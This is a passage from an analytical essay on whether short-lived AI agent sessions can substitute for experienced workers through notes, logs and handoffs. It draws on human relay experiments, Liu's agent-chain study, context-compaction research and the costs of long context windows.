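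Their criticism applies well to knowledge that workers could have written down but didn't. Examples include the thin Fogbank records and Patel's compaction summary, which left out the reason for an optimisation. In *Transforming learning* (Gibson, 2026), a Los Alamos article, former nuclear test director Ron Cosimi recalls that scientists were too busy testing weapons to think about preserving what they knew. It passed "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". The laboratory has since made more than 100 video recordings of its experts, many of them close to retirement, and the team designing its newest warhead writes down its decisions and processes as it goes.

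Other facts stay unwritten because nobody knows that they matter, as with the Fogbank impurity. The original staff didn't know it mattered either, so keeping them would not have supplied the missing fact. At most, they would have avoided the trouble by continuing to make the material in the old way. The best-known part of the Fogbank story is therefore weak evidence for the value of experienced people, and better evidence for caution in changing a process that works. Microsoft (2016), in a magazine for software developers, concluded from Fogbank that even a large investment in documentation can't catch everything, which is true of long service as well.

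Group A's ability to see where an extension belonged is closer to what Polanyi had in mind. The economists still have a point here, because group A could explain what was wrong with a proposal as soon as it saw one. But it could not write out the right answer to every possible proposal in advance. A successor who lacks the skill needs either long practice or somebody to ask.

Los Alamos still depends on long practice. One of its physicists told Gibson that people in weapons design physics need five to ten years to become truly productive. The laboratory's in-house course for them lasts three years and takes up to 20 hours a week. The laboratory has also organised the introductory material for staff on the new warhead into one package, which saves each person an estimated 55 hours of searching, or about half of one percent of five working years. The package covers only part of what they must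 learn, but the comparison suggests that most of the time goes to something other than finding the right documents.

### What identical copies and complete logs change

One advantage AI agents have over group B is that copies of a model share their weights, so nobody needs to pass on general skill in programming or experimental design. Los Alamos has to spend years training each new physicist, whereas a developer has to train a skill into a model only once for every copy to have it.

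A shared background should also make notes easier to write. Naur observed that differences in competence and experience cause trouble even within a team that stays together. An instance writing for a copy of itself can expect the copy to understand a phrase much as it would.

But a reader with the same weights as the writer will probably overlook the same things. A two-year project will also probably go through several model versions, so later instances will often be reading documents written by a model with different weights.

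Skill at reading code may make up for some of what the notes leave out. *Holding A Theory*, an essay by the programmer codepoetics, argues that a program passes on part of its theory through traces in the code that refer to one another. The essay says that a language model lacks a theory of the program it is working on and so tends to extend the program in aberrant ways, as group B did, but that the model is "inhumanly good" at following the traces.

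This is one programmer's impression, though Naur's case suggests how to test it. A researcher could ask a fresh instance to propose an extension to a program, and have someone who knows the design judge whether it uses the existing structure or patches around it. Ordinary software tests wouldn't show this because, as Naur points out, programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all work correctly, and only some of them keep the structure sound.

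The agents' other advantage is that software can log everything they do: each command, each file they open or change, each result, and the reasoning the model writes out. No human researcher leaves such a record. A complete log contains most of what a worker could have written down but didn't, if it came up during the session.

A log can also preserve facts that nobody recognized as important at the time. For example, an experiment might have worked only because it used an outdated version of a software library. If the log includes the version numbers, another instance can find the cause months later by comparing the old run with a new one, or can repeat the old run exactly. A factory can't repeat an old production run exactly, and a log of the original Fogbank process would have revealed the impurity only if somebody had measured it.

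For a language model, a complete log can do something that no record can do for a person. While the model works, its internal state depends only on its weights and on the text in its context window. If *W* stands for the weights and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the pieces of text so far, then

state = *f*(*W*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

Another copy has the same *W*, so loading the same text into it puts it in practically the same state as the original, though the two may then diverge because their output is partly random. If a session has built up a theory of a program, a copy that receives the whole context gets that theory too. A handoff note or compaction summary is a different text and produces a different state, which may or may not be as good.

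The method stops working when the log outgrows the context window. Suppose, for illustration, that each session produces 400,000 tokens and the window holds a million. The window then fits two and a half sessions, but after 50 sessions the log is 20 million tokens, or 20 windows. Somebody then has to choose what the next instance reads, which again requires knowing in advance what will matter. Parallel work adds another problem, because when ten instances each produce a log, none of them has seen all ten.

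The shared weights don't contain anything the instances learned on the project either, so all of it has to pass through text. Plain facts lose little this way, but judgement is harder to pass on. A researcher who has run 300 experiments looks at the next one differently as a result. An instance that can search the log of those experiments has the evidence for the same judgement, but it has to work the judgement out again in every session, from whatever part of the log it reads. The people who first made Fogbank also had evidence, in their own production failures, but it took a later investigation to turn such evidence into an explanation. One study of chains of agents has tested whether fresh agents can do this from a full log.

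A laboratory could also update the model's weights by training it on the project's logs. This might produce the missing judgement, but it would be a form of continual learning, and the argument for documentation is that agents can do without continual learning.

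## Relays of people who each worked for minutes

The people who inherited Naur's compiler and the Fogbank process could study what they had for as long as the job lasted, but a fresh AI session has much less time. In three experiments, people worked under similar limits, contributing for minutes at a time and relying on what others had written. One experiment went badly and two went well, for reasons that help show when short sessions can work.

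### The idea behind Ought's relay

In 2018 the research organisation Ought ran a programming relay, the closest human counterpart to a project run on fresh AI sessions. It wanted to know how much difficult thinking people could do in small pieces, with each person unaware of the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces this way of working with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives immediately. If every copy can delegate in the same way, the second level has 10,000 copies and the third has a million. Ought asked which problems, if any, the person still couldn't solve.

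The factored cognition hypothesis holds that people can solve complex problems by repeatedly splitting them into easier, self-contained sub-tasks. Goldhaber and Evans explain in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020) that a person can solve a self-contained task without knowing what it is for. For example, a piece of a hard physics problem would have to make sense to someone who doesn't know the problem is about physics.

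Ought cared about this because the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed a way to make AI systems more powerful while keeping them on the tasks people give them. A developer would train a model to imitate people at small tasks, have many copies work together on a larger task, train the next model to imitate the whole group, and repeat. One reader of Goldhaber and Evans's post commented that it is easier to collect examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. But such a system could compete with other AI only if large problems can be broken into small pieces.

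The relays were a harder test than the argument for documentation requires, because a fresh AI instance may read the overall plan and often has hours to work. A failed relay therefore wouldn't refute the argument, though a successful one would have strongly supported it.

### Ten minutes each on a mathematical puzzle

From September to November 2018, Ought's volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing short programs. One puzzle is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly four other cubes. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who had not seen the work. Ought enforced only the time limit. Volunteers could read everything their predecessors had left and decide whether to write code, plan or tidy up. Most did not have time to both understand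 a hard problem and make progress on it, so they depended on earlier volunteers to set out smaller tasks.

In all, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and put in 48 hours of work. On 25 of the problems the chain grew to more than five people. They solved four.

Goldhaber and Evans compared the times of these four relays with estimates of how long one person would have needed. The relays took 240 minutes in total, about 1.7 times as long as the estimated total of about 141 minutes for one person working alone.

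The ratio makes the relay look better than it was, because it leaves out the 36 problems that nobody finished, which took up eleven twelfths of the time. Counting them gives 12 hours of work per solved problem, but that figure is unfair to the relay, since some volunteers would have failed at the same problems alone.

Untidy notes caused much of the trouble. In the discussion below the post, one player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading them took all ten minutes. The player spent other turns cleaning up the notes so that later players could use them. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a well-defined step. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest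 of the problem.

Bugs were harder to isolate. A mistake in one line of code lasted through 41 players' turns, or nearly seven hours of work at ten minutes each. The same player said that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and a ten-minute turn rarely allowed that. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) adds that players could not trust code written by strangers, who did sometimes introduce bugs.

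Players helped the next person by restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for sub-problems, and keeping a list that marked which tasks were ready to start. But most people needed several turns to learn to improve the next player's position instead of making as much progress as they could themselves. By Ought's interim count, 98 people had taken 281 turns, fewer than three each on average, so many of them probably never learned this.

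One reader suggested that one in every few players should only organise the notes, because a player who expects to write code loses time before giving up and tidying instead. One of the players replied that the volunteers on at least one problem had come up with this plan themselves and written it into the document.

The experiment can't support a firm conclusion. Many players had little experience with such puzzles, and some could not have solved them alone, so a chain could have failed for reasons other than the handoffs. The experiment also lacked a rigorous control group, so Goldhaber and Evans warn against comparing the relay and solo times directly. When a reader asked what the experiment had settled, Goldhaber answered that he could conclude little from it, since the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software might each explain the poor results.

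Another of Ought's experiments divided the work into smaller pieces and lost more time. Groups of seven to ten people answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, by splitting each question into a tree of sub-questions. People generally had 90 seconds for each contribution. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours. Ought suspected that the frantic pace made the problems harder than necessary. It became more hopeful about giving people more time to think and instead limiting how much text they could pass on, for instance to 400 characters.

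### Two lives and a message

Chains of people did much better at learning unfamiliar video games. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Everyone played the same ten games, in which coloured blocks moved around a grid. The researchers told players only which keys to use, so the players had to work out which block they controlled, what killed them and how to win.

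Each player had two lives per game and then wrote a message for the next person in the chain. The message box already contained the message the player had received, which they could keep, change or delete. Part of each player's pay depended on how well the next player did. The next player read the message and started from the first level.

The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. On average, each later player in the chain completed about 1.5 more levels than the one before, so the eighth completed roughly ten more than the first. Later players also needed fewer key presses to complete a level.

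Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average individual and took about as many lives to get there. Across games, the areas under the two groups' learning curves had a correlation of 0.87. This shows only that the same games were hard for both groups, so the claim that they learned equally fast depends on the levels reached and the lives used.

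The comparison is imprecise for other reasons too. The chains were at a disadvantage because each new player had to replay the early levels, while individuals restarted from the level they had reached. Individuals may have taken more risks because losing a life set them back little. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately.

The median message grew from two sentences to six. In a game about pushing blocks, one chain's message became a short set of rules covering which colours to push together to make a yellow block, which blocks never move, and why to keep blocks out of corners. Concrete rules and instructions were associated with better results for the next player, but length alone made no difference. Players who did well edited the text more than those who did badly. This protected the chains, because a player who failed on the first level usually left a good message in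 place, and the next player often completed the whole game.

A later experiment with similar games showed that false advice is more dangerous. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) gave some players advice from a person who had already played the game at length. The advice cut the median number of attempts they needed from 4 to 2.25. It helped least in games that depended on quick reactions, as Patel's saxophone example would suggest. About 11% of the messages contained mistakes. One player, wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, avoided them for the first three attempts, while other players touched them five times on average. A false warning can last a long time because it discourages players from running the test that would disprove it. Colas and colleagues also ran two-life chains of AI learners, a design that other researchers have since tried with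 language-model agents.

### Short tasks for programmers who stay

Programmers can also work well in short turns if somebody prepares the tasks. For *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza (2022) recruited 28 developers to write part of the software behind an online shop. Fourteen worked alone with ordinary tools. The others worked in two groups of seven on microtasks, which are small, self-contained tasks with a 15-minute limit.

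The software assigned each microtask at random. The developer saw one function (a named piece of code that does one job), its description and its tests, but none of the surrounding code. They picked one behaviour that the description called for and the code still lacked, wrote a test for it and made it work. In other microtasks, they reviewed someone else's contribution and accepted or rejected it. Each session lasted four hours, including about three and a half hours of programming.

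| | Developer working alone | Group of seven on microtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours working at the end, out of 39 | 5.3 | 29.5 |
| Behaviours per developer per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Time to first line of code | 52 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Time to first finished task | 164 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Seven people thus did between five and six times the work of one, and the difference in quality was not statistically significant. But only two groups did microtasks, so their averages are based on two programs.

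The most striking figure, 44 minutes against 164, exaggerates the microtask developers' advantage, because a first microtask contained about seven lines of code and a first ordinary task about 51. The time to the first line is a fairer measure of how quickly newcomers got started, and by that measure the microtask developers were only 13 minutes faster. They also had a ready-made programming environment, while the others had to set up the project and find their way around 2,035 lines of existing code.

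Reviewing and testing caught many mistakes. Reviewers rejected 89 of the 224 contributions they examined, or 40%. Microtask developers each wrote 97 lines of tests on average, while only one of the 14 solo developers wrote any tests. This checking also led to rework, and only 54% of the code that microtask developers submitted remained at the end.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of short-lived workers. Aghayi and LaToza compared a group with one person, not with seven developers working together in the usual way, so part of the speedup comes from having more people. The tasks were also short, but the workers stayed for four hours and completed about 32 microtasks each. By the end they knew the tools and had seen many of the functions, and they could answer one another's questions.

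The four-hour limit also left most of the benefit of experience unmeasured. Solo developers spent much of their session learning the project, which they would not have had to do again on the second day. Over a month, their output per hour would probably have risen, and the 25% gap between them and the microtask developers might have widened.

### Why the results differ

| | Ought's puzzle relay | Video-game chains | Microtask groups |
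|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn | 10 minutes | About 5 minutes | Up to 15 minutes |
| What the next person gets | All the notes and code | A short message | One function, its description and tests |
| Who divides the work | The players, as they go | Nobody | The researchers, in advance |
| Result | 4 of 40 problems solved | About as fast as one person learning alone | About a quarter less output per person |

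Longer turns leave more time after the reading, but they can't explain the whole pattern, because the game players had the shortest turns. They spent around 50 minutes on ten games, or about five minutes per game including reading and writing. That was enough for many small experiments, since someone who touches a yellow block and dies learns a rule within seconds and can state it in four words. A ten-minute turn on a Project Euler problem often ended before an idea had worked or failed, so the person could describe only a half-finished attempt.

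Each game player also started a new game with only advice from earlier players, and could check most of it in the first minute. Relay players inherited code as well as notes, so a fault in the code affected everyone who built on it.

Before the session began, the researchers divided the microtask groups' program into functions that each did one describable job. A developer could finish part of a function without knowing the rest. Relay players had ten minutes to find the divisions themselves, in puzzles where the main difficulty is often seeing which steps would lead to an answer.

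Aghayi and LaToza did not count preparation in their comparison, but they give figures from an industrial project in which a designer and an engineer prepared the work for two weeks and six people then built a web application in four. In *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?*, Saito, Iimura and colleagues (2020) report that the project's contributors got started in under two hours and produced a small program with few defects, but had trouble staying motivated. A project staffed by agents would also need someone to do the two weeks of design. The result therefore supports having a few workers who understand the whole project and many others who don't need to.

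AI research contains work of both kinds. An instance with an eight-hour session can write, test and correct code many times, so it can leave its successor definite findings, as the game players did. But a week-long training run outlasts the session that started it, so a later instance has to interpret the result from the plan and the log. Nobody can divide a research project completely in advance, because each result may change which experiments are worth running. Someone has to keep dividing the work throughout the project, and if no human does, instances that are new to the work have to do it.

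Agents would lose fewer turns to reading than the relay players did. The one-line bug is more worrying, because a chain of 41 copies might still miss it, even though each agent would have more time to look for it than any of the players had. Copies tend to overlook the same things.

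## Chains of AI agents that pass on a short note

In Tessler and colleagues' study, chains of people learned video games about as fast as people who played alone. Liu (2026) gave chains of AI agents a similar task in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, and they did worse. Liu also tested agents that passed on the full record instead of a note, and a single agent that kept its memory throughout. These comparisons make the experiment the closest test so far of whether new instances with documentation can replace an experienced worker.

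### Small worlds with hidden rules

Liu's 56 worlds are small text programs whose rules the agent has to work out. In one *life*, the agent reads a screen, replies with one to five short actions and reads the next screen. The life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks certain rules. Nobody tells the agent the goal, but a row of five marks shows its progress. The score for a life is the highest mark the agent reached, from 0 to 5.

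One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the required dial settings by being off, dim, bright or blinking. The first button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. The second button completes the operation, but only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one other move first. If three moves pass without a correct completion, the life ends. Four completions light all the marks. The agent sees only that lamps change and lives end, and must work out which of its actions caused this. The designer's note for this world gives the whole rule in 261 characters, about two sentences.

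Each world comes in 16 versions that share the rules but differ in layout, starting values and solution. Every life uses a new version, so a successor gains nothing from a memorised route. The objects have invented names, which keeps models from relying on what they learned in training.

A handoff can fail because the writer never understood the task, or because the writer understood it but left something out. In real work, these two causes are hard to tell apart. Liu could separate them because the rules of each world form a list of five to eight facts, and another model can check any note against that list. Liu also made sure that a short note could be enough. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the designer's note and in 0.6% without it.

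### Six conditions

| Condition | What the player of each life receives | What the note-writer can see |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | – |
| Designer's note | All the rules, in at most 300 characters | – |
| Ordinary relay | The previous player's note | The previous note and the writer's own life |
| Relay with informed writers | The previous player's note | The same, plus the record of every earlier life |
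| Full-record relay | The record of every earlier life | – |
| Single agent | Everything it has seen and written itself | – |

The first two conditions are single lives that mark the ends of the scale. The other four are sequences of eight lives, in which all the players meet the same versions of a world in the same order. In the relays, a new agent plays each life. Agents' notes are limited to 300 characters, and the record contains the screens and actions but not the agents' reasoning. For the sequences, Liu compared average scores in lives five to eight, when the agents had had time to learn.

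Six models went through the four main conditions:

| Model | No information | Ordinary relay | Single agent | Designer's note | Share of learning not passed on | Eight relay lives equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 single-agent lives |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
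| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

Every model learned less in the relay than alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gained 2.45 marks from its own history (4.41 − 1.96). Its relay scored 0.64 marks lower than the single agent, losing 26% of that gain. In most cases the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life.

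The chains learned slowly, but they were still improving in the last life. A company that can afford twice as many sessions might accept the slower learning, but it would also have to wait twice as long, because the sessions in a chain run one after another.

### Where the loss arises

Liu ran the two costlier relays mainly on the worlds where each model had lost most. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored:

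- *R* = 1.65 in the ordinary relay;
- *C* = 3.47 in the relay with informed writers;
- *F* = 4.29 in the full-record relay;
- *M* = 4.24 as a single agent.

Each condition differs from the next in one respect, so the total loss splits into three parts:

*M* − *R* = (*C* − *R*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*M* − *F*)

2.59 = 1.82 + 0.82 − 0.05

Repeated summarising, in which each writer works from the previous note and one new life, lowered the score by 1.82 marks, or 70% of the total loss. Condensing the full record into 300 characters once lowered it by another 0.82. Replacing the agent after every life caused no measurable loss. The fresh agents scored 0.05 marks more than the single agent, with a margin of error of about half a mark either way.

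GPT-6 Astra showed the same pattern more strongly. Repeated summarising accounted for 82% of its loss, and its fresh agents beat the single agent by 0.49 marks. Repeated summarising accounted for only 40% of the loss for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, because it also wrote poorer notes when it had the full record.

Choosing the worst worlds probably overstates the marks lost to repeated summarising, since Liu ran only three chains per world and some worlds would have been chosen partly because of bad luck in those runs. On all 56 worlds, informed writers recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 60%. The same selection makes the result on replacing agents more convincing, because it favoured worlds where the single agent had done well, which should have made the fresh agents look worse by comparison.

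This last result is good evidence for the documentation argument, because an agent that had only read about earlier lives played as well as one that had lived through them. It needed only a record of what its predecessors did and what happened, not their reasoning. Patel's saxophone students could not have done this with any amount of text, so his comparison is misleading for tasks like this.

The ordinary relay is evidence against a different version of the argument, in which each worker leaves a short summary and nobody keeps or reads the full record.

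### Why rules went missing from the notes

After one life, GPT-6.1 Sol's relay notes correctly stated 30% of a world's facts. The share rose to 50% by the fifth life and stayed there, although the designer's notes fit all the facts into the same space. In the machine worlds, where agents must infer the rules from indicators such as lamps, notes from late in the chain correctly stated only 17% of the facts.

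The chains were good at keeping facts but poor at adding them. A fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Agents corrected a false statement 16% of the time and repeated it 60% of the time. False versions of the facts were rare overall, but on the ten worst worlds, 18% of the claims in late notes were false, 65% described only what had happened in one life, and 16% were true general rules.

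Liu's explanation is that agents record conclusions in their notes, but a rule that takes several lives to work out isn't yet a conclusion when the early notes are written. At that stage, there are only scattered observations that no single agent can interpret. Agents leave these observations out because they don't know which ones matter, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. The makers of Fogbank similarly didn't know that the impurity mattered.

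A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly losses compound across notes. Suppose an agent can see a rule only by comparing three observations, and each of three successive agents makes one. With the full record, the third agent can state the rule. In an ordinary relay, the first observation must survive two notes and the second must survive one. If agents keep a puzzling observation in their notes 30% of the time, the third agent has all three observations with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they keep it 80% of the time, the probability is 51%.

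Longer notes have more room for puzzling observations, and they helped. GPT-6.1 Sol's score in the ordinary relay on its ten worst worlds rose from 1.65 with 300-character notes to 2.48 with 600 characters and 3.83 with 1,500, but rose no further with 3,000. Informed writers gained nothing from 1,500 characters, since they could consult the observations in the record.

Better instructions helped little or not at all, and they cannot supply evidence the writer has never seen. Asking writers to revise the inherited note instead of starting afresh gave 1.98. Asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57, slightly worse than the plain request. At 1,500 characters, asking writers to mark what they had verified and record what they could not explain gave 3.49, compared with 3.83 for the plain request.

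Notes of 1,500 characters, or about 250 words, recovered 84% of the loss on these worlds. This makes the main finding less discouraging, because real handoff notes are often longer. But these notes were five times as long as a complete statement of the rules. A note five times as long as everything worth knowing about a two-year research project would be too long to expect each new session to read.

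### Stronger models lose on harder problems

The loss was largest on worlds that a model could learn only with effort. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds that it could solve alone within two lives, 0.62 on the 20 that took it three or four lives, and 1.01 on the 23 that took longer or that it never solved.

The two strongest models lost the most in machine worlds and in craft worlds, another of the six types. They lost little in types where the weaker models lost a lot. The weaker models lost less in machine worlds because they learned little there even with a full memory, and so had little to pass on. With a better model, the loss therefore still occurs, but in harder worlds. This matters for research because laboratories tend to give their best models problems that those models can only just solve.

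Liu does not claim that losses of this size would occur in real work. The worlds are synthetic and small, their rules never change, and the models come from only two providers. Liu tested informed writers on all 56 worlds with only one model, and ran the full-record relay on only ten worlds for each of three models. Liu has not released the code, so others cannot rerun the experiment as it stands. The agents left behind only notes and records, whereas an agent that writes software also leaves the software.

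### Summaries of summaries in working agents

Many agents in everyday use work like Liu's ordinary relay. When an agent compacts its context, that context usually includes the previous summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) attributes this to the expense of going back to the full history each time.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) found the same danger as Liu in a smaller test. A model read a long document in pieces and then had to recall twelve facts from it. It recalled between 33% and 56% of them when it kept overwriting its memory with a new summary, and about 95% when it could search an archive of the original pieces. The model was tiny by current standards, with 1.5 billion weights, so a stronger one would probably lose less.

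Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed agent runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary. After its history is summarised, an agent cannot distinguish what an earlier session observed from what the summariser inferred, and it treats both as fact.

Yet summaries of summaries often work well. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including bug fixing, command-line work and web-style research. The agents had to compact their history at limits of between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points compared with keeping the full history.

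In the most extreme version, the agent took one action, updated its summary and started a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 70.2% of the bugs in a standard test this way, compared with 70.0% with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 82.4% this way and 84.4% with its full history.

Belcak and colleagues' result probably differs from Liu's because their agents had more to work from outside the summary. The agents received the original task again in every context and still had the code they had changed, so they could reopen a file or repeat a test whenever the summary left something out. Liu's agents could not replay an earlier life. A bug report also describes the problem at the start, while Liu's agents had to discover even what the goal was.

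The quality of the summaries probably matters too. Belcak and colleagues found that general summaries did worse than briefs written for the remaining work. These briefs kept the task nearly word for word and added the current plan and whatever the next steps needed. By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that compressing the context made agents' success fall faster as the number of dependent steps grew, and warns against simply cutting text to save money.

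Belcak and colleagues accept that compaction can destroy something the agent later needs. They give the example of an agent that tosses coins and must eventually report the result of one particular toss. A fixed-length summary cannot hold an endless series of results. Like Liu, they propose keeping the full record where the agent can consult it.

A larger context window has shown some benefit on longer tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours for each of 42 tasks, with a context window of either 200,000 or a million tokens. Both versions could use files and progress notes. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, so the files and notes did not fully make up for the smaller window.

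*EdgeBench* also tested agents that pass on nothing. On 17 tasks, one continuous twelve-hour run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts scored 36.1. Experience helped, but the separate attempts still reached 84% of the continuous score, and they could have run side by side in two hours. This supports the premise that many parallel instances can make up for lost experience, at least on tasks where a score shows which attempt was best.

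### Could a new instance read months of records?

Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This is easy in the small worlds, which leave a far shorter record than a research project does. If every move brought up a screen as long as the typical opening screen, the record of seven lives would be roughly 10,000 tokens, about 1% of a million-token window.

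Epoch AI estimates that a person's work amounts to about 100,000 tokens of text a day, or about 35 million a year, if they read 30,000 tokens a day and think for six hours at the speed of speech. Six months of work would fill about 18 context windows of a million tokens each. Screenshots of half an hour's work would fill one of these windows, and screenshots of eight months' work would take 10 billion tokens.

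The lower estimate is more relevant because agents' records are mostly text, but agents also produce text quickly. In Belcak and colleagues' bug-fixing test, agents with their full history produced an average of 48,000 tokens per bug using Claude Opus 4.5 and 22,000 using GPT-5.6 Sol. A million-token window would hold the records of 20 to 45 such fixes.

OpenAI's context window is about as long as Anthropic's. The *GPT-6 Astra* developer page lists it as 1.05 million tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports that the start-up Refiant says its model accepts 10 million tokens. By Epoch AI's estimate, that would hold about 100 days of a person's work.

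Reading a full context window is affordable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million when the model rereads cached text. Loading a million-token record and rereading it from the cache at each of 100 further steps would cost about $28. A single reading of a full window costs more with GPT-6 Astra, about $18, because OpenAI doubles the input price for requests above 272,000 tokens.

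Reading the whole 18-million-token record once would cost about $144 on Claude Fable 5.2. A project could easily pay that once a day for the instance that writes the notes. If 100 new sessions a day each read it too, that would cost $14,400 a day. Liu's results with informed writers suggest that only the note-writer needs the full record, although new sessions would still lack whatever a single compression leaves out.

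The models have also become much better at finding things in long texts. In one standard test, a model has to pick out a particular passage from among similar ones. In texts of about half a million to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post.

Finding a passage is easier than reasoning about many passages together. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested leading models from early 2026 on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier questions, but every model's scores fell sharply as the questions got harder. Newer models may do better. The worlds where Liu's relays failed required reasoning about many passages together, because the agent had to notice what observations from several lives had in common.

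An instance can also search a record without reading all of it, and AI companies are starting to support this. OpenAI introduced an experimental setting that lets Codex, when it runs on GPT-6 Astra, keep notes across context windows without repeatedly compressing them and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that, after compaction, Claude Code tells the agent where it can read the full transcript.

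Searching works well when the question is clear. Belcak and colleagues put long documents into files and let agents open only the parts they chose. The agents almost always did at least as well as they did with the whole text in view, and the amount they read hardly depended on the document's length. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a small model to divide a long text among copies of itself, each with a window of 8,000 tokens. On one test with documents above 40,000 tokens, the small model matched GPT-5.4 with a million-token window.

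It is harder to search for a pattern that nobody suspects. An instance that sees a training run fail can look for earlier failures, but it may not think to look for the data change that preceded each one. Epoch AI suggests that models could use idle time to connect new information with old. A laboratory could also assign some instances only to reread the record and look for patterns.

The cost of doing this thoroughly depends on how many distant observations the pattern involves. Suppose a laboratory divides 18 million tokens into 36 pieces of half a million each. A million-token window holds two pieces, so reading all 630 possible pairs would bring any two observations together at least once. This would cost about $5,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price, leaving aside the space and money needed for thinking. Bringing any three observations together would require pieces of a third of a million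 tokens each. That makes 54 pieces and 24,804 combinations, which would cost about $200,000 to read.

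## Newcomers to a codebase and what notes save them

Liu's agents inherited only text, but a programmer who takes over a project also inherits its code, which they can run and test. The code shows what earlier programmers decided, though seldom why. Researchers have measured how much slower newcomers to real software are than people who know it, and how much notes can reduce that difference.

### How much faster maintainers are

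METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran a small comparison for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It took five recent issues (requests for a fix or a change) from one of its own code repositories. The maintainers, who look after the code, resolved them as part of their ordinary work. Outside contractors then tried the same issues, and maintainers scored the results. A score of 1 meant they could merge the code into the project unchanged, 0.75 meant it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first.

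One issue contained two separate jobs, which made six in all. Times for both groups exist for only four of them.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min | 1 |
| Correct a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Half of the divided issue (slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min | 1 |
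| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

According to the paper's summary, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. But the extra time varied much less, from 64 to 93 minutes. Getting to know the project seems to add a fixed amount of time to a job rather than multiply its length. If it added 80 minutes to a 40-hour job, a contractor would finish in 41 hours and 20 minutes. Four cases are too few to establish that the added time is fixed, and a longer job probably requires more background than these did.

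Two participants in an online forum debated the same point. One wrote that newcomers take many times longer than insiders on jobs of a few minutes because insiders bring months of context to them. For a job that takes an insider a month, the same participant guessed that a newcomer would typically need two months, or perhaps six in a particularly tricky field. The other agreed that the gap should narrow as tasks get longer, but suspected that it may not start to narrow until tasks run well past an hour, because newcomers can't absorb much in less time. Neither had measurements for long tasks. Even if learning the context takes a fixed amount of time, fresh instances would have to spend that time again in every session.

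The 5-to-18 multiplier reflects more than missing project context. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques that the repository used, such as a program for tracking data versions. The three AI models that tried the issues, all from 2024, knew the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. In about 30 attempts, none of them managed to add the comments to the ten files. A present-day model would do better, and it would still have the general knowledge that the contractors often lacked, so the multiplier probably overstates what it's missing.

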